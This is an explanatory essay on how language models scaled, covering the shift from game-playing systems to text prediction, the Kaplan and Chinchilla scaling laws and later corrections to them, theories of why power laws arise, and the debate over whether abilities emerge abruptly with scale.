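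Supporters of language models often cite this essay, but it does not mention language models or give researchers a reason to prefer text prediction to self-play. It recommends general methods that improve with more computation, namely search and learning, and it credits both search and self-play for the progress in Go. It therefore supports AlphaZero at least as well as GPT-3, since both systems used such methods without hand-coded chess strategy or grammar. Sutton also wanted AI systems to make their own discoveries instead of containing what people had already discovered. AlphaZero, which used no human games, fits that aim better than a model trained on human writing, and Sutton later criticised language models.

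*The Scaling Hypothesis* defines the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that researchers need only find a network design that scales and suits many kinds of data. On this view, they can then train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks in the data.

Much of Branwen's evidence comes from games, including OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, so the hypothesis is not specific to text either, but it does require varied experience. In experiments Branwen cites, systems trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels and got worse at others, while systems trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. On this view, Universe was right to aim for variety but had no easy way to achieve it, whereas text was already varied.

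GPT-3 made the scaling hypothesis more credible but did not prove it. Its results showed that the benefits of size continued up to 175 billion parameters, but not how much further they would go. Branwen knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted when GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say which abilities the next reduction in loss would bring.

### What similar spending bought

Researchers turned to language models even though game-playing systems had used far more computing power. GPT-1 took 0.96 petaflop/s-days to train, or a month on one machine with eight chips. AlphaGo Zero, published eight months earlier, had used roughly 1,900 times as much, and OpenAI Five used about 800 times as much. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the first two models to use more than 10²³ FLOP both played Go. No language model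 reached a similar scale until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020.

Epoch AI lists no later game-playing models above that threshold. Each AlphaStar agent would fall well below it, because the rough total for AlphaStar in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* covers 12 agents.

With GPT-3, language models caught up with the largest Go program in training compute. GPT-3 used about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI made that estimate in 2018 and aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. The two systems may therefore have used equal amounts, or GPT-3 may have used several times more. Similar amounts of compute produced very different abilities. AlphaGo Zero was the strongest Go player in the world, but it could only play Go. GPT-3 could attempt dozens of kinds of task, including some that its developers invented after training it, though it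 was rarely the best at any of them.

The comparison between the Go system and GPT-3 was not controlled, since they came from different years and used different kinds of network, and GPT-3 was far larger. The sentiment neuron model helps separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. It also learned by predicting text, but it trained on a narrow range of text and its skill was narrow. Much of GPT-3's breadth therefore probably came from the variety of its text, which a larger budget for Go could not have provided.

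### DeepMind's route

DeepMind changed course later than OpenAI. Gwern Branwen, writing as an outsider in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), thought DeepMind believed less strongly in scale. In Branwen's view, DeepMind expected to have to invent the components of intelligence one by one, though each might then improve with more compute. Branwen doubted that it would risk the company on one very large model.

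DeepMind published a language model, Gopher, in December 2021. With 280 billion parameters, it was larger than GPT-3. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, which applied next-token prediction to the company's older interests, such as games. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and the movements of a robot arm into tokens, and trained one network of about 1.2 billion parameters on all of them. The same network could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks. Gato learned its games mostly by imitating task-specific systems trained through reinforcement learning, so it still depended on simulators and rewards. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023. In December the combined group released Gemini, a family of models trained on text, code, images, sound and video.

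### Was the games period a mistake?

Karpathy told Patel that for several years "everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games", and that this was "all a bit of a misstep", one that the early OpenAI also made. He wanted AI that could do something like an accountant's job, and he did not see how games would lead there. He is also critical of his own work on Universe. Its web tasks were much closer to office work than Dota was, but he now says that OpenAI attempted them far too early.

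The compute figures give this view some support. By Brown and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's compute budget for Dota could have trained five GPT-3-style models with 6.7 billion parameters, each over four times the size of GPT-2. But that comparison relies on hindsight, because in 2018 nobody had shown that a model of that size would be worth the money. Before then, games can hardly have held language models back by using up compute, since GPT-1 needed only one machine.

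Others think work on games prepared the laboratories to build larger language models. The Dota team had learned how far scale could take existing methods. People and skills also moved from one project to the next. Alec Radford and Tom Brown, listed first on the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers respectively, had both helped connect games and other programs to OpenAI's Universe. Christopher Berner, listed first on the Dota paper, helped prepare OpenAI's computing clusters for GPT-3. Some of the engineering was new, however, because GPT-3 was too large for one chip's memory and its developers had to split the network itself across many chips.

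It is harder to show that OpenAI came to believe in scale because of its work on games. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who worked on Universe, the sentiment neuron and the GPT models, has said that neural networks needed data, compute and "conviction" that combining them would work. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes this remark, which was about neural networks in general. The GPT-3 paper credits him as an early advocate of scaling generative models, so his conviction may not have depended on Dota.

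Karpathy mainly objects to the order in which researchers did things. He accepts that AI systems can learn to use a computer through trial and error, and points out that developers now train them this way. These systems, however, start from a language model, which has already learned what a web page is for.

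## How do scaling laws work, and how far can they be trusted?

Nobody had predicted which abilities GPT-3 would have, but OpenAI had good reason to expect a low loss. Four months before GPT-3 appeared, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave formulas for how a language model's loss falls as model size, training text and compute grow. These formulas are scaling laws, like the one Jones later fitted to Hex. A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it uses a law fitted to small runs to choose that model's size and estimate its loss. The law does not show how a lower loss will affect the model's abilities.

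### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss on text they had kept out of training. As long as nothing else was holding the model back, the loss followed a power law in parameters, in tokens and in compute:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
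- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop/s-days and the best model size for each budget

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always has the same proportional effect on the output. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5% whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Because the exponents are so small, large improvements require very large increases in scale.

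| What grows | Cut in loss when it doubles | Cut in loss when it grows tenfold | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | About 9,000-fold |
| Tokens | 6% | 20% | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | About a million-fold |

A model with a loss of 3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 2.67, which corresponds to about 14.5 equally likely tokens.

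The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Within reasonable limits, the shape of the network hardly mattered, and a wide model with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. The type of network did matter, since an older design called the LSTM matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The models' loss on books and Wikipedia also fell along with their loss on the kind of web pages they had trained on.

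Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. They found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as many tokens. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers acted on this finding. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but both trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, as did DeepMind's Gopher.

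### The Chinchilla experiment

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same trade-off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split.

One method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to set nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. Plotting loss against model size for each budget gave a valley, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had too little training. The bottom of the valley showed the best model size for that budget.

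Their remaining method was to fit one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, which a perfect predictor would reach. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like". The term A / N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training text.

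The best split follows from this formula and the approximation C ≈ 6ND. At a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when the gain from the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the missing tokens, which happens when

α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

Replacing D with C / 6N shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The formula gave an exponent of 0.46, and the other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

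By their estimates, a model trained with Gopher's compute should have had only 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, which give these losses:

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
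| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Calculated loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher's shortage of text cost it almost five times as much as its limited size, so further growth in size could have gained little.

The trained models' results confirmed this. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Forecasters had expected the best system to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

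The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain passages from the tests, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Wikipedia result than on the MMLU one. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, and its ratio became a rule of thumb. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that developers therefore often train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model takes less compute to run. The formula behind the rule also assumes that the text is new to the model, and repeated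 text needs a different law.

### Why the two studies disagreed

When compute increases a hundredfold, the optimal model size grows 29-fold under Kaplan's exponents but only 10-fold under Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both laws at 10²¹ FLOP by training a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the optimal size under Kaplan's law, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the optimal size under their own Chinchilla law. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

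Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate explained their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues set it to decline over about 130 billion tokens. In runs that used far fewer tokens, it had hardly fallen by the end, so the loss was higher than it needed to be and the study would have underestimated how well shorter runs could perform. Hoffmann and colleagues believed that this helped make model size seem to matter more than data as compute grows, but they did not show that it changed the exponent.

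Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the idea with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size (the number of tokens processed between updates), so the first row below should be compared with that figure. These results are for one of their two datasets, and the other gave similar results.

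| Setup | Exponent a in N ∝ C^a |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan's study | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out of the count understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the study and 90% for the smallest. During warmup, the opening phase of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire ideal run for many small models. Those models had to train on extra text to complete it, which made the best number of tokens appear to hardly grow with compute.

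Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run barely changed the exponent, and Porian and colleagues obtained Chinchilla's exponent with a constant learning rate. Hoffmann's explanation was therefore wrong, although lowering the learning rate does reduce the loss.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached much of the same answer mathematically. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which store the list of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. These parameters are a negligible share of a large model, but they make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. As a small model grows, its other parameters increase proportionally faster than its total, so leaving out the embeddings exaggerates how fast the model should grow.

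Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, excluded embeddings from the parameter count and applied it to models of the sizes Kaplan had used. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

Both explanations support Chinchilla's exponent and show why extrapolation is risky. A mistake that affects small models more than large ones changes the slope of the fitted line, so the forecast error grows with model size. Kaplan's formulas fitted the small models well, but the advice drawn from them led several laboratories to build models that were too large for their compute budgets.

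### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the overall properties of a gas without describing its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the behaviour of molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory for language models. They acknowledged that this made it hard to know when to trust their laws.

One proposed explanation for the power law is that some patterns in text are much more common than others. Suppose a text draws on a very long list of facts and skills, and the kth most common one appears with a frequency proportional to 1 / k^1.34. A model with room for the n most common ones still makes errors on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1 / n^0.34. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the loss above the floor falls as N^−0.34, as in Chinchilla's formula.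 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind, the quantization model, in 2023. It fits Branwen's observation that models learn easy, common patterns before rare ones, but it depends on the assumption that the frequencies themselves follow a power law.

Another explanation relies on geometry. A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width, but it must track far more than m features of the text. The features therefore overlap and interfere with one another, which researchers call superposition. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that this interference adds a loss of about 1/m. Liu also argues that the layers work mainly by averaging out one another's errors, which adds a loss inversely proportional to the network's depth.

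Kaplan and colleagues calculate that a transformer has about 12 × depth × width² parameters, excluding embeddings. If depth and width grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so both of Liu's terms fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent, about 0.33, is very close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted.

The blog post *scaling laws* describes a formula for the data exponent that Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart derived in 2026. The formula predicts the exponent from two statistics of the training text, one of which is how much easier it becomes to predict the next token as the context gets longer. Researchers can measure both statistics before they train anything, which makes the theory easier to test.

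None of these theories is settled. Several mechanisms produce the same curve, so a good fit cannot show which one produced it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by someone who has trained models, acknowledges that practitioners often know what works without understanding the theory well. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for simpler cases pointed to exponents of about one half. Their fitted values were lower, and they hoped that better models and training methods would raise them. On that view, the exponents partly reflect current methods and are not fixed properties of language.

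### How firm are the constants?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked Hoffmann's formula by recovering the data from a published figure. The figure showed each training run as a coloured dot, so they read the model's size and compute from the dot's position and its loss from the colour. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs and got different constants:

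L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2,085.4 / D^0.366

Hoffmann and colleagues set their original fitting program to minimise the average error across runs instead of the total, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. One of the lead researchers confirmed this. The paper also rounds β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone raises the extra loss from limited text by about 13%.

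The early stop also made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

The correction strengthened the study's main conclusion. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla's own design. The corrected constants imply about 20.

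More detailed conclusions are less reliable. With the new constants, the calculated loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a gap about half as large as with the original constants. The new constants also imply that a large enough model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, which the original constants ruled out for a model of any size.

The floor matters most in long extrapolations. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they estimate it along with the other constants, and the two fits give values of 1.69 and 1.82. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens, which would require 100 times the compute, the calculated loss is 1.81 with the original constants and 1.89 with the new ones. That difference is larger than the calculated gap between Chinchilla and Gopher.

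Kaplan's formulas set no lower limit on the loss, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that it could not fall to zero. They also found that their laws would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, where the law for compute would start to predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The predicted loss at that point was about 1.7, which they suggested might be a rough estimate of the lower limit. Their figures for compute and model size could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but within months GPT-3 was trained with more than a third of that compute.

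The missing floor also helps explain why the two studies disagree about how fast loss falls with compute. In Kaplan's study, loss fell as compute to the power −0.057, before the correction for batch size. In Chinchilla's, the part of the loss above the floor fell with an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178, depending on the constants used. Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's method to losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula, using small models and leaving out both the embeddings and the floor, and got an exponent of about −0.07.

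Even with a floor, a power law may be only an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so their law might still overestimate it. The best model size also depends on the type of text. On computer code, their exponent for model size was 0.53 instead of 0.49. Besiroglu and colleagues cite another study in which higher-quality text favoured larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

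Poor reporting makes scaling laws harder to check. Kaplan and colleagues did not list the exact designs of their models. Pearce and Song found that later studies differed over whether to count embeddings and whether to include a floor on the loss, so their exponents are often not comparable. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) examined 206 candidate studies and found only 24 that both fitted a law in parameters and tokens and gave enough information to identify the runs they used.

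### Why the choice of training runs matters

Many developers fit their scaling laws to models all trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. Kricheli and colleagues show that such runs cannot reliably separate the effect of model size from that of data. If the number of tokens, D, is always 20 times the number of parameters, N, the two terms of the formula rise and fall together. If the exponents α and β are also nearly equal, as they usually are, very different constants fit the results almost equally well.

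Suppose both exponents are 0.35. With A = 400 and B = 2,000, the loss above the floor at 20 tokens per parameter is about 1,101 / N^0.35. With A = 750 and B = 1,000, it is almost the same, so no experiment at that ratio could distinguish the two pairs. But at 200 tokens per parameter, the loss above the floor is 27% higher with the second pair than with the first. A developer planning a small, heavily trained model would need to know which pair was right.

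Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 ratios between one and five tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, which gave a much wider spread of ratios. They fitted four kinds of scaling law to each set, using five collections of text, and tested the predictions on further runs. Laws fitted to the wider set predicted better in 97.3% of comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the narrower set. Laws fitted to the narrower set matched their own training runs more closely, so a closer fit did not mean better predictions.

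The practical effect can be large. On Wikipedia text, the fit to the narrow set implied that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.36, while the fit to the wide set implied C^0.68. Even the second figure is doubtful, because that fit estimated the lowest achievable loss as zero.

This evidence comes from very small models, and part of the test used ratios that favoured the wider set. When Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten published collections of other people's runs, some with over a billion parameters, the more varied selections did better only about half the time. The mathematical problem with a single ratio applies at any size, but it is still unclear how much a wider spread helps large models in practice. Kricheli and colleagues' test found that 13 of the 24 published designs had too little spread to separate the two effects well. Hoffmann's design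 passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

Researchers also choose the form of the equation. Chinchilla's formula adds the effects of size and data, while one of Kaplan's lets them interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two ideas. On one large set of runs, its formula's error in extrapolating to larger models was 0.47, about a third of the Chinchilla formula's 1.48. In the most distant extrapolations on the same data, the two formulas were almost equally inaccurate, with errors of 2.32 and 2.46.

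A scaling law can be fitted using a single ratio of training tokens to parameters if the planned model will use that ratio too. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters at a fixed ratio and used them to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. This is accurate enough to be useful in planning a training run, but the target model was less than twice as large as the biggest model in the fit.

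## Which abilities appeared with scale, and could they have been predicted?

Developers can estimate a large model's loss from small training runs, but the abilities people use it for have improved less regularly with scale. Performance on some tasks improved steadily as language models grew, while on others it stayed near zero across a wide range of sizes and then rose quickly. Researchers still disagree about whether these rapid rises reflect sudden changes inside the models.

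### Abilities that came from predicting text

GPT-2 could summarise a news article although nobody had trained it to. Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after the article and let the model continue. This abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" often comes just before a short summary on the web. The summaries were poor, but their scores fell by 6.4 points without the abbreviation, so GPT-2 had learned something about what usually follows it.

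Other skills improved steadily with size. One test asks for the last word of a passage, which people can work out only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. The GPT-2 study tested four models ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and their accuracy was 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, from smallest to largest.

GPT-3 showed a more uneven pattern. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and put 50 to 100 worked examples in the prompt for each task below. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

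| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Removing inserted symbols | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 7.1 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
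| 175 billion | 100.0 | 29.2 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

The trivia scores rose with each increase in model size. Addition barely improved over the first four models, then went from 12% to 56% when the model roughly doubled in size. The largest model got 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about 10% of five-digit ones. No model could reverse the letters of a word, perhaps because GPT-3 reads tokens rather than single letters.

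GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers to its arithmetic test. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

The symbol task is the best evidence that GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt. The model had to turn strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into words. It solved 8% with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Few people write such puzzles, so the training text probably contained hardly any. For more ordinary tasks, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a task it learned in training.

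### Mathematics in 2026

Six years after GPT-3 struggled with five-digit sums, language models were solving research problems in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model, gives a score of 97.6%. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI revised the problems between the two scores, so they are not exactly comparable, but the revision could hardly explain a gap of more than 90 points.

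The same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. The computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out work on their own) found the proof in 88 hours.

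Credit for this result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. If Buckmaster is right, the September result is better evidence of how fast AI can complete such a proof than of whether it can find the central idea.

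These results are limited evidence of what pretraining can achieve alone. The scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from base models, which had only been pretrained, but OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), and does not separate their effects. The Navier–Stokes proof also took thousands of agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after pretraining, though more pretraining compute still helps.

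### The claim that abilities appear abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the best-known account of sudden abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. On a graph, the score stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part of the line.

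"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects results from earlier studies of models from several laboratories, including many results from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests written by volunteers. For each ability, the paper lists the smallest model that had shown it.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
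| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

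A model that had crossed a threshold could still be bad at the task. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of three-digit sums, though its accuracy was clearly above zero.

The last row shows how wrong a forecast could be. GPT-3 scored 49.4% at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues suspected a flaw in the design and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. A researcher with only these results would have had reason to think that scale could not solve the problem. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and was trained with about eight times as much compute, did better than chance.

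Some techniques also work only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, helped LaMDA only at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but improved models with around 100 billion.

Wei and colleagues thought the scale needed for an ability could change. Better training data can lower it, and another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions. Chinchilla passed the MMLU test with 70 billion parameters, while Gopher needed 280 billion.

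### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised the main objection. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring method makes the improvement look sudden.

Suppose an answer takes n steps, such as writing the digits of a sum, and a model's loss on each step is L. The model then gets each step right with probability p = e^(−L). If the steps are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. The table shows the results for ten steps.

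| Loss per step | Chance that one step is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model improves from five to seven to nine correct steps in ten, a score that counts correct steps rises steadily, while a score that counts only perfect answers stays almost at zero until about nine in ten and then climbs steeply. The size of the test also matters, because a model that gives a perfect answer once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on 200 questions and look completely incapable.

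Multiple-choice tests also hide gradual progress, because they usually give a mark only if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any other. A model that gives the right option 24% and a wrong one 28% scores zero, while a slightly larger model that gives them 29% and 27% scores one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that in both cases an underlying quantity changes smoothly, but the test records only whether it has passed a threshold.

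Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They then added many more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

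"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, whose tasks used 39 preferred scoring methods. The emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand appeared under only four of these methods. More than 92% appeared under two all-or-nothing methods, exact match and multiple choice. For tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly, the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately made an ordinary image network appear to acquire an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

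### What that explanation leaves open

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers was falling in models whose scores were still near chance. That supports Schaeffer and colleagues, but we can't use it to predict the model size at which scores will start to rise. All-or-nothing scoring also can't explain why models become good at the individual steps when they do.

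The GPT-3 evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues could use only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They could not have seen a sharp change between the last two sizes, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that there may have been one. If we roughly assume that every two-digit addition takes three independent steps, the scores of 8.9%, 11.9% and 55.5% imply that the models got 45%, 49% and 82% of single steps right. The all-or-nothing score exaggerates the jump, but much of it remains in the per-step estimates.

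The steps of a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few tokens decide whether an answer succeeds. It cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were "key" tokens. Models that predicted these tokens better also performed better on tasks, with a correlation of about −0.96 between perplexity and performance. Their predictions of the other tokens hardly mattered. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, the formula gives it a 37% chance of completing 100 tokens without a mistake. If only nine of those tokens matter, its chance of success is 91%.

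A smooth score may also measure the wrong thing. If a model answers 1,204 when the correct sum is 8,204, three of its four digits are right, but the answer is off by 7,000 and useless to an accountant. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a strict measure but gradually on a finer one. The strict measure is the relevant one for someone who needs the sum. In the ten-step example, a model whose accuracy per step improves from 0.7 to 0.99 goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable, even though nothing inside it has changed suddenly. The finer measure is more useful to a researcher who wants a warning before the model becomes dependable.

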